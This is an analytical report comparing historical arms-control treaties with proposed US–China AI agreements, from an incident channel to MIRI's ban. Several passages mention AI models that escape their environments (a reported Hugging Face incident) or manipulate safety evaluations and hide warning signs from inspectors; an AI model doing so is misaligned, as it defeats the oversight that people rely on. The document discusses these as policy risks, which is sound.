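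New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank, says this ended the inspections and notifications at the core of the treaty. Russia said it would keep to the warhead limits, and as far as outsiders could tell, it did or came close. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

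The limits held for several years after the inspections stopped. One explanation is that by then Russia didn't much want to exceed them, and had missiles and warheads in storage in case it changed its mind. An AI limit would be harder to maintain without inspections, because the gains from breaking it would probably be larger.

### Bans that most countries joined

The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest example for sceptics of a global AI agreement. It came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its three sponsors, yet at about the time it joined, it was setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories that grew into a biological weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in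 Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

The United States suspected the truth about Sverdlovsk but couldn't prove it. It also accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" for use in Laos and Cambodia, but scientists later concluded that it was probably bee droppings. Western governments only got a good picture of the Soviet biological weapons programme when one of its directors defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the treaty came into force. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. A year later, Chayes and Chayes wrote that the violations the United States alleged every year were all contestable except the Krasnoyarsk radar, although those allegations had included the biological programme.

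American compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention didn't prove much about the treaty's effectiveness. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, largely because his advisers saw little military use for them. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that the State Department still raises concerns about Russian compliance.

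The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, and its record is much better. By July 2023 its members had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The most important exception is Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but kept some back, and in 2017 its forces killed more than 80 people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun.

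International investigators blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate at the UN Security Council. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted in 2018 to let the treaty's own organisation assign blame, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, but the Assad government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that governments tend not to demand challenge inspections of a country backed by a great power. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The United States and China wouldn't need a backer, since both have Security Council vetoes.

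The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a large and unequal sacrifice from most of its members. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and three of those, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. American alliances helped limit the spread, as did American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes. Several members cheated. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was able to do some of its secret work at a site that inspectors regularly visited, because they checked only the buildings and materials it had declared. Governments responded with the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The International Atomic Energy Agency now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

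| Agreement | In force | Who checked | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | attachés and spies | oversized ships; Japan left |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | since 1970 | international inspectors | secret programmes; North Korea left |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | satellites | one illegal radar; the US left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | since 1975 | nobody | huge secret Soviet programme |
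| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | satellites; inspectors until 2001 | banned Russian missile, according to the US, which left |
| Montreal Protocol | since 1989 | national reports and air measurements | illegal CFC-11 production |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | since 1997 | international inspectors | Syrian attacks |
| New START | 2011–2026 | satellites; inspectors until 2020 | Russia suspended it; it expired |

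Dodge and Hochberg's examples are less useful than these. The winners of the First World War imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany, so it is better evidence about enforcing a punishment than about two rivals limiting themselves. Atoms for Peace spread nuclear technology, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. That is a good reason to be careful about offering AI technology as a reward for joining an agreement, but it isn't evidence that limits fail.

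The four treaties in the table that have ended lasted 13 to 31 years, much longer than the five-year term some AI proposals suggest. But construction cycles may be a better measure than calendar years. A battleship took three or four years to build, so the Washington treaty lasted about four cycles. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so four cycles would take about 16 months. This crude estimate is close to the 19 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's main example.

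### Why the Montreal Protocol enforced itself

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, sees the Montreal Protocol as a rare agreement that changed what countries wanted to do. His *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) contrasts it with promises to cut greenhouse gases. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make that cut, but none did. World emissions rose by a third. Each country would have paid the full cost of its own cuts but received only a small share of the benefit, and those that failed faced no penalty.

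CFCs posed the same problem. The Montreal Protocol dealt with it by restricting trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. A simplified version of Barrett's argument is that a country joins if

b + t × n + m > c

where b is what it gains from its own cuts, c is what they cost, n is the number of other countries that have joined, t is the trade it would lose with each of those countries by staying out, and m is any payment it gets for joining. Suppose b is 1 and c is 10. Without trade measures or payments, the country stays out however many others join. If t is 0.3, it joins once more than 30 others have. If a good substitute for CFCs cuts the cost from 10 to 4, it needs only more than ten. With a payment of 2 as well, four is enough.

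The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like the trust game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. *Earth stewardship*, which draws on Barrett's work, describes climate cooperation in these terms and cites the protocol as evidence that such cooperation can work.

Governments also had to believe the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade sanctions. Members would probably have carried it out, because a country that stayed outside and exported cheap CFCs would have undercut members' producers and offset some of members' cuts. According to Barrett, the threat was so credible that members never had to impose the sanctions. The Protocol limited both consumption and production, so a company couldn't avoid the limits by moving its factory abroad. Its obligations were also permanent, unlike Kyoto's five-year targets.

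Giving up CFCs was fairly cheap, which helped. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several other advantages, including scientific agreement and a danger, skin cancer, that people could easily understand. Some influential countries stood to benefit enough to justify acting alone. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and its largest CFC producer, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements.

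If the United States would have cut its CFCs anyway, the Protocol may have made less difference. In a 1994 passage quoted by Downs and colleagues, Barrett himself wrote that it might not have improved much on what countries would have done without it. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Protocol had a real effect. Both views could be right if the Protocol mattered more in some countries than in others. China joined only in 1991, after the members had set up a fund to help poorer countries with the cost. Had it stayed out, its manufacturers would have had little reason to stop making CFCs.

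An AI agreement could copy some of this by allowing chip sales only to members, but if China or the United States stayed out, a trade ban would hurt the members nearly as much as the outsider. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, similarly warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work for climate might not be credible or seem legitimate.

An agreement on AI has the advantage of needing only a few countries, since two would cover most frontier AI development. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds that only a "small" number of countries can fully cooperate without outside enforcement, though depending on the problem, three can be too many or 200 few enough.

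Substitutes for superintelligence are harder to find. A specialised system that designs drugs or reads scans might give a hospital most of what it wants from a superintelligence, but it would be useless to a general who wants a superintelligence to win a war.

### What a good compliance record proves

Governments mostly do what their treaties require. Lawyers and political scientists argued in the 1990s about whether this shows that treaties work.

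Chayes and Chayes thought that nobody could measure the overall rate of compliance with treaties. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but never invaded Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia, and there's no sensible way to turn that record into a percentage. They preferred to assume that governments tend to comply, partly because officials follow established rules by default, and partly because governments don't have to sign treaties that are against their interests. They cited the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two centuries of American foreign policy and found only 40 interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient enough to raise serious doubt about keeping it. They thought most violations came from vague wording, a lack of capacity or the time it takes to change an economy, so the best remedies were clearer rules, help and discussion, and punishment was seldom useful.

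Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was usually good, but argued that governments may mostly choose treaties that require little of them. They imagine a school official who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, counts no more wrong notes at concerts than before, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and punish cheating by suspending their agreement. If the agreement cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating. A larger cut makes cheating more tempting, so deterring it takes a longer suspension. Even if cheating would end the agreement for good, the largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37%.

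The early nuclear agreements did little to constrain either side. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Good compliance with limits like these is very weak evidence that a cap on AI would hold if it stopped a company halfway through its most important project.

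One case that Downs and colleagues discuss is especially relevant to AI. From 1954 an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades tankers discharged at least three times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began requiring separate ballast tanks, which made the discharges unnecessary. Almost every owner installed the tanks, although they were expensive, because inspectors could see whether a ship had them. Ports could detain a ship that didn't, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. A rule about chips and data centres is similarly easier to check and enforce than a rule about what developers do with them.

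The INF Treaty and START I are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because both made deep cuts without formal penalties. START I reduced warheads by about 40%. They reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much before it collapsed that nobody can say what it would have built without the treaties. They also concede that new ideas, technology and changes of government have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

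Sceptics seem to have the better argument about what compliance rates prove, but that argument also gives some reason for hope. If governments avoid treaties they expect to break, a deep AI agreement signed by the United States and China would have a better chance of lasting than their rivalry suggests. The Soviet Union is the obvious counterexample. It signed the biological weapons ban while preparing to violate it, which it could do because nobody was going to check. Good inspections give a government planning to cheat more reason not to sign, so they may help even before an agreement takes effect.

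A treaty's lifespan isn't a reliable measure of its success. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than fifty years, but for at least 17 of them one of its sponsors was violating it on an enormous scale. The INF Treaty has ended, but the missiles destroyed under it are still gone. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, uses years in effect as one measure of success but warns that context matters too. An AI agreement that collapsed after five years could still have been worthwhile if researchers had used the time to make the technology safer. It could also have made things worse if both sides had spent those years stockpiling chips to develop AI rapidly once the agreement ended.

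An agreement can also fail when every member complies with it. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept fully to its quotas, but the quotas were so high that whale numbers crashed. An AI training threshold would fail the same way if it were set too high or left unchanged for too long.

### Which technology AI most resembles

AI agreements are most often compared to nuclear arms control. Baker (2023) uses this comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* to study AI development that relies on thousands of chips. Like a nuclear weapons programme, frontier AI development needs scarce inputs and large, expensive sites. Only a few countries can do either, and rivals think either could decide a war.

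But two countries with nuclear weapons can deter each other even if one has more, whereas a superintelligence might overcome the other side's defences. AI is also a commercial product, unlike nuclear weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers can earn from $500,000 to $3 million, so an AI inspectorate would struggle to keep its staff. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have also barely needed to change since 1997, while AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

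If AI is like nuclear weapons, the United States and China will probably reach real limits eventually and keep most of them for a decade or more. The problem is that reaching them could take decades. The United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years after Hiroshima to sign their first test ban, and went through the Cuban missile crisis in that time. They took 27 years to limit their missiles.

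The comparison with biological weapons is much bleaker. A trained model is small and easy to copy, like a culture of bacteria, and the same laboratory can do medical research or make weapons. If AI followed the same course, governments might sign a ban fairly quickly, refuse to let anyone verify it, and take ten or twenty years to discover that one of them had cheated. The main difference is that frontier AI still needs enormous data centres. It is also far more valuable than biological weapons were to Nixon, which makes cheating more likely.

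The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the most hopeful precedent for an AI agreement but in most respects the weakest comparison. A few large companies made most CFCs, trade measures were effective, and the damage fell on everyone, including the countries that caused it, as it would with uncontrolled superintelligence. However, scientists could measure the ozone hole, and no one expected to dominate the world by making CFCs. Even under these favorable conditions, the treaty came 13 years after the first scientific warning in 1974. The comparison would be much closer if an AI system caused a large and unmistakable accident.

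For very large training runs, battleships may be a closer match than any of the three. They were expensive, hard to hide and central to national power, and when the expense became frightening, the countries building them agreed on limits within three months. The limits held, with some minor cheating, until one country decided it would no longer accept second place, a decision China could well make too.

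The right comparison will also change with the technology. As long as building a dangerous model requires a site that satellites can see, AI is somewhat like shipyards and nuclear plants, and history suggests that an agreement has a reasonable chance of lasting. As the necessary computation falls, AI will become more like biology, where an agreement without inspectors failed badly and nobody has yet set up one with inspectors. The nuclear and naval treaties had decades before their technology changed that much, but an AI agreement might have only a few years.

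## Proposed AI agreements compared, from an incident channel to a ban

A few years would be long enough for some proposed agreements but much too short for others. The US–China incident channel could start work within weeks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that might have to last decades. Five other proposals fall between them.

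### Warnings and promises

The incident channel would require the least of its members. The United States and China would rapidly warn each other about serious AI incidents, according to Bessent's description in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, so either government could drop the channel without notice.

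The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests counting stolen models, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and behaviour outside intended limits, and allowing about 72 hours to report them. Under this rule, the United States would have had about three days to tell China about the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which an American company's models had escaped. *Qiushi*'s website later blamed that incident on America's market-first approach, so a government that reports an incident also gives its rival something to criticise. Nobody would check whether governments reported incidents, or penalise them for staying silent.

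The incident channel would be easy to set up, but the bigger danger is that one side won't answer when the other calls. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would help if an AI incident looked like an attack.

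The understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions would be harder to check, and neither government has announced a way to do so. Suppose an officer approves forty targets a minute from a list drawn up by an AI system. A human is involved in every decision, but only for a second and a half. The evidence would be the software's records and the officer's memory, and no army would show those to its rival during a war. Both leaders could agree to this easily because they gave up little. The understanding would probably end in the first war in which one side thought it was losing battles by waiting for people to decide, and outsiders might not find out for years.

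### Agreed brakes and declared training runs

Some commitments would take effect only if AI became more dangerous. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development they will slow or pause when the signs appear. The signs could include AI doing more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating their safety tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual growth in a developer's compute. Neither government would have to accept a permanent limit on the pace of development, and each could sign in the hope that it would never have to slow down.

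The hard part would be deciding which country has to slow down. American developers are ahead, so their systems would probably show the warning signs first. If only the country with the dangerous system has to slow down, the United States would be promising to stop while China caught up. If both have to, American progress could halt work at Chinese laboratories that had done nothing dangerous. The governments would also have to set the triggers above present conditions, or the slowdown would start on the first day. Amodei was already pointing to accelerating AI-assisted research when he called for a slowdown in September.

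Most of these signs are visible only inside a laboratory, with growth in compute the main exception. A model that is good at manipulating evaluations might also hide the sign that inspectors were looking for. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants to make cheating detectable, and harmful enough to the cheater, that compliance is the better strategy.

Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It has no treaty behind it, but banks become wary of countries on its lists, and small countries often change their laws to get off them. Large countries have less to fear. The task force's reviewers criticised the United States in 2006 and again in 2016 for letting people own companies anonymously. Congress passed a law against this in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted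 American companies from it. A pact on warning signs could easily fail in a similar way, with a powerful member disputing that a sign had appeared and carrying on.

Daley's reference case would mostly replace such judgements with an agreed compute threshold. Developers would have to declare any training run above it in advance and let monitors follow the run. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run jointly by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when they didn't match. The parties would agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach, and penalties could include extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Daley doesn't specify how long the agreement would last or how a country could leave.

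Daley thinks such a deal is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Even if both signed, a truthful declaration might end the agreement. If China declared a training run ten times larger than any American one, the United States would have been warned, as agreed, but would have no right to stop the run. It might respond by starting a bigger one or trying to sabotage China's. The agreement could also quietly become irrelevant, because developers can make finished models more capable by using more computation for each answer, which involves no new training run to declare.

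### A managed slowdown

Plan A would limit development itself. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries would reach agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. AI Futures Project thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it for good, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

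*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, describes an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would move nearly all of these into data centres that each side could audit. Companies could keep training and selling models below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time, but they would have to publish how they train their models.

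Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years. But Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project itself rates core parts of this work as not started or not on track. An agreement in 2029 leaves some time to catch up, if somebody pays for the work now.

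The chips that inspectors miss could still matter. If they missed 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, about 300,000 would remain hidden. The project's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese effort could divert 0.5% of the world's compute, which in 2026 would be roughly the hidden cluster of 100,000 chips considered earlier. By 2029, the same share would provide much more computation. Alexander reports that the project expects a runaway advance using the missing 1.5% to take more than a decade.

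Publishing research would help a secret project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates that 38% of all progress would leak in a form such a project could use. Isolating auditors and researchers would cut the leak to 7%, but then nobody else could judge whether the models were safe. With open research, outsiders would get about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions.

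The plan's most unusual feature is how it prepares for the deal's collapse. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where it couldn't defend them from China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its data centres before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller agreed stocks of chips. Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own, and that such exposed data centres would tempt governments to seize them, or to destroy them during a false alarm. False alarms are a serious problem because they could lead to the loss of the data centres that gave both countries a reason to stay in the deal.

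The plan's own estimate of the chance that something like it happens is 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, or 3% to 15%, according to Friedman. Friedman thinks the distribution of power is the main obstacle. China would get American algorithms and time to catch up, terms that Washington would probably refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. Alexander argues that China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing, which supports Friedman's point about Washington.

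If the two countries signed, a breakdown would be more likely than successful cheating. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of collapse or serious decline at about 50% over ten years, and the chance of a secret project overtaking the agreement at about 20%. Each country would regulate its own companies, and there would be no global regulator. If one government wanted to raise the ceiling and the other didn't, the first would have to wait or leave the agreement. Gan's main example, in which cooperation lasts less than 19 months, suggests the five-year pause would be the most fragile part.

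### A 20-year moratorium and an open-ended ban

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* has three phases, the first of which is the 20-year moratorium. During that time, governments would ban systems that can escape their controlled environments and AI that improves other AI. They would also require models to have predictable limits and developers to get licences for models above a certain size. National regulators would enforce the rules under an international treaty. Later phases would build international institutions, including a joint research project called GUARD, and eventually allow powerful AI that is safe.

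A fixed compute threshold could not do this job for 20 years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three every year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations at the start would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ at the end. A single H100 could do that in 12 minutes. The ban on AI that improves AI would slow this trend, but human researchers contribute to it too. Regulators would therefore have to rely more and more on tests of what a system can do, and two governments could interpret the same results differently.

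The plan relies on independent regulators, which would make it hard for China to sign as written. It also doesn't address defecting governments until its second phase, when the treaty would already be in force. The twenty-year moratorium would span at least four American presidential elections and probably a change of leader in China, and any new leader might decide that it was protecting a rival's secret project.

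MIRI has published two versions of its treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The trillion-parameter run in the earlier example would use 90 times that many. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and hand over all their training code. Further training of an existing model could use no more than 10²³ operations.

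The draft also covers fairly small groups of chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000) into a declared site. Sixteen H100s running at 40% efficiency would need five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could match the capability of today's 10²⁴ run in about 67 days. MIRI therefore wants to ban research into better training methods as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the later version, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

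The two versions differ on who would be in charge. The first has a 15-member council, with a seat for each permanent member of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could order up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, which would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. China or the United States could therefore face an inspection it had voted against. The later version starts with a council of just those two countries. They would find that easier to accept, but neither could outvote the other.

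The ban would have no end date. Governments might lift it once researchers had a multi-year record of solving AI control problems and experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and would lose all its large clusters. Enforcement could extend to military strikes. MIRI's *Summary* says members would not have to enforce the ban against non-members, but would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to do so.

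The later version admits that the treaty would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets, and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it. It also says the treaty could plausibly end if leaders strongly suspected, even without proof, that a secret project would build superintelligence despite the ban, and decided to build it themselves.

| Proposal | Obligation | Members | Checking | Duration and exit | Enforcement | Main obstacle to signing | Likeliest end |
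| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel | warn of serious incidents | US, China | none | open-ended; either can stop | none | defining an incident | nobody answers, or the trade truce collapses |
| Military statement | keep humans involved | US, China | none announced | no term announced | none | agreeing on exact wording | a war that rewards speed |
| Wagman's pact | slow or pause when warning signs appear | US, China first | imperfect; cheating made risky | brakes apply when triggered | costs for cheating | who has to brake | a disputed warning sign |
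| Daley's reference case | declare large runs and admit monitors | US, China, with help from chip hosts | records, chip inventories, access on request | no term given | extra inspections, lost market access | a leader that expects a monopoly | an alarming declaration |
| Plan A | stay under a shared ceiling; pause 2035–2040 | US and China, then others | audited data centres, open research | 2029–2040; destroy new data centres if it fails | exposed data centres | loss of the American lead | breakdown in relations |
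| *A Narrow Path* | ban dangerous capabilities, license large models | intended to be global | national regulators, international oversight | 20 years for the first phase | shutdowns, lost licences | independent regulators in China | a new leader, or cheaper training |
| MIRI's treaty | no runs above 10²⁴; no research towards superintelligence | US and China lead; all countries wanted | chip counts, inspections, interviews | unlimited; 12 months' notice without chips | sanctions, then force | too little fear of extinction | suspicion of a secret project |

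### How many countries have to join

An agreement between the United States and China might be enough at first because they have nearly all the leading developers. MIRI's later paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next-closest country would probably need a couple of years. The two countries could use that time to bring others into the agreement, but they couldn't safely ignore them for a decade.

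Chips in other countries would be a problem from the start. The United States and China could forbid their own companies to train models abroad, but they couldn't inspect a data centre in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates without the host's permission. Daley acknowledges that a real version of the reference case would need such countries to cooperate. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology. Alexander describes a much smaller role for other countries, which would be observers with almost no vote and would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in exchange.

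Taiwan would be particularly difficult. Counting chips as they left the factory would mean letting Chinese inspectors into TSMC's plants, on an island that China claims as its own. Taiwan's government might refuse, or ask for a firmer American promise to defend it, which China would not accept. A neutral agency could do the counting instead, but China would still have to agree to the name Taiwan signed under.

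Another gap is that no treaty can recall models that developers have already released to the public. MIRI's paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, both above its proposed limit. Anyone can download either model and train it further. The draft limits such further training by its members to 10²³ operations, which a company outside the treaty could complete in 29 days with 100 H100s. An agreement could still stop developers from releasing stronger models, which would be much more useful to a country starting late.

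As training requires less compute, the number of countries that matter to an agreement would slowly grow. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, a country with one-hundredth of the leaders' compute could match their 2026 models in a little over four years without buying more chips. Progress is also uneven. MIRI's paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could add several countries before diplomats had time to respond.

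The strongest argument for starting with two powers is that it would be faster. They have the most AI development to limit and the most to fear from each other, and many other countries depend on one or both of them for trade or security. MIRI expects nearly all other states to follow if the two lead. But the agreement would depend entirely on their relationship, and a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could end it.

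A coalition of willing countries could start work before the American and Chinese leaders both want an agreement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control chipmaking equipment and factories that nearly everyone needs. Together with the United States, they could test inspections on one another and set conditions for access to chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an encouraging precedent. Seven exporting countries founded it after India's nuclear test in 1974, and China joined in 2004. But thirty years would be far too slow for AI, and the Chinese government would see a coalition without China as another set of export controls.

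One country could also go first. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American work. Regulating first would show China that the offer was serious. But it could leave the United States with less to offer in negotiations, and it would work only while China still relied heavily on copying.

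Universal membership has the best long-term case. Once ordinary amounts of compute are enough to build a dangerous system, any country outside the agreement could become a refuge for developers. Smaller countries are also more likely to accept inspections under rules they helped to write. But universal membership would be hard to achieve. Chatham House argues that most international institutions lack the power to constrain leading governments and companies, and that the UN's search for consensus could reduce an AI agreement to whatever the most reluctant members will accept.

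A disaster might change that. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, and cites Chernobyl's effect on nuclear safety rules. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents, but they didn't ban reactors. An AI accident might similarly turn the US–China channel into a global one without producing any limit on development.

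The best arrangement is probably to negotiate limits between the United States and China, bring in the chip-producing countries before anyone signs, and open incident reporting to all countries from the start. As training got cheaper, some other countries would become able to build what the agreement forbids, so the original two would need to offer them full membership rather than observer status.

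### What stricter terms would buy

Agreements that remove more risk are generally harder to sign, but they aren't always harder to check. Inspectors can compare a declared training run with a count of chips, but they can hardly check how carefully an officer reviewed a target. Wagman's pact would require less restraint than MIRI's treaty most of the time, but it would require closer access to what laboratories know about their models.

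Modest agreements do not necessarily last longer than strict ones. Governments lose almost nothing by abandoning an incident channel, as the fate of the 2024 talks suggests. A strict agreement gives them more reason to leave, but it can also give them chips, income and information that they would lose by leaving. A longer term more clearly reduces the chance that an agreement will last to the end. Plan A's 50% chance of breakdown over ten years works out to about 7% a year, if the risk is the same every year. At that rate, a 20-year moratorium would have a 25% chance of lasting its full term, and a 30-year ban about 13%.

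*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, puts the chance of a great future at 20% with no slowdown, 50% with ten years of crude compute caps and 95% with ten years of Plan A done well. These are an advocate's personal guesses. On these figures, the crude caps add 30 percentage points and Plan A adds 75. Assuming a failed agreement is no better or worse than none, the caps would be the better goal if they were more than two and a half times as likely as Plan A to come into force and last. They might be, because they don't require companies to publish their research or governments to build data centres beside their rivals. But the author warns that a badly run pause can leave the world worse off, partly because it uses up the political will for a better one.

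Critics and supporters of the strictest proposals agree on much of what to do first. Friedman would begin with notifications, inspections of declared civilian clusters, shared safety tests and conditional relief from export controls. MIRI's paper also includes a staged route that starts with transparency and builds up to the full ban. Going step by step is risky because it takes time. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and AI developers could make the first draft's thresholds meaningless much sooner than that.

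Early steps are therefore more useful if they create things that later steps need. An incident channel can build working relationships between officials, but neither government would learn from it where the other's chips are. Daley's agreement would produce an inventory of chips and a staff of experienced inspectors, both of which a later cap would need. Developers could keep building in the meantime, which makes the agreement easier to sign but also means that it might remove very little risk by itself.
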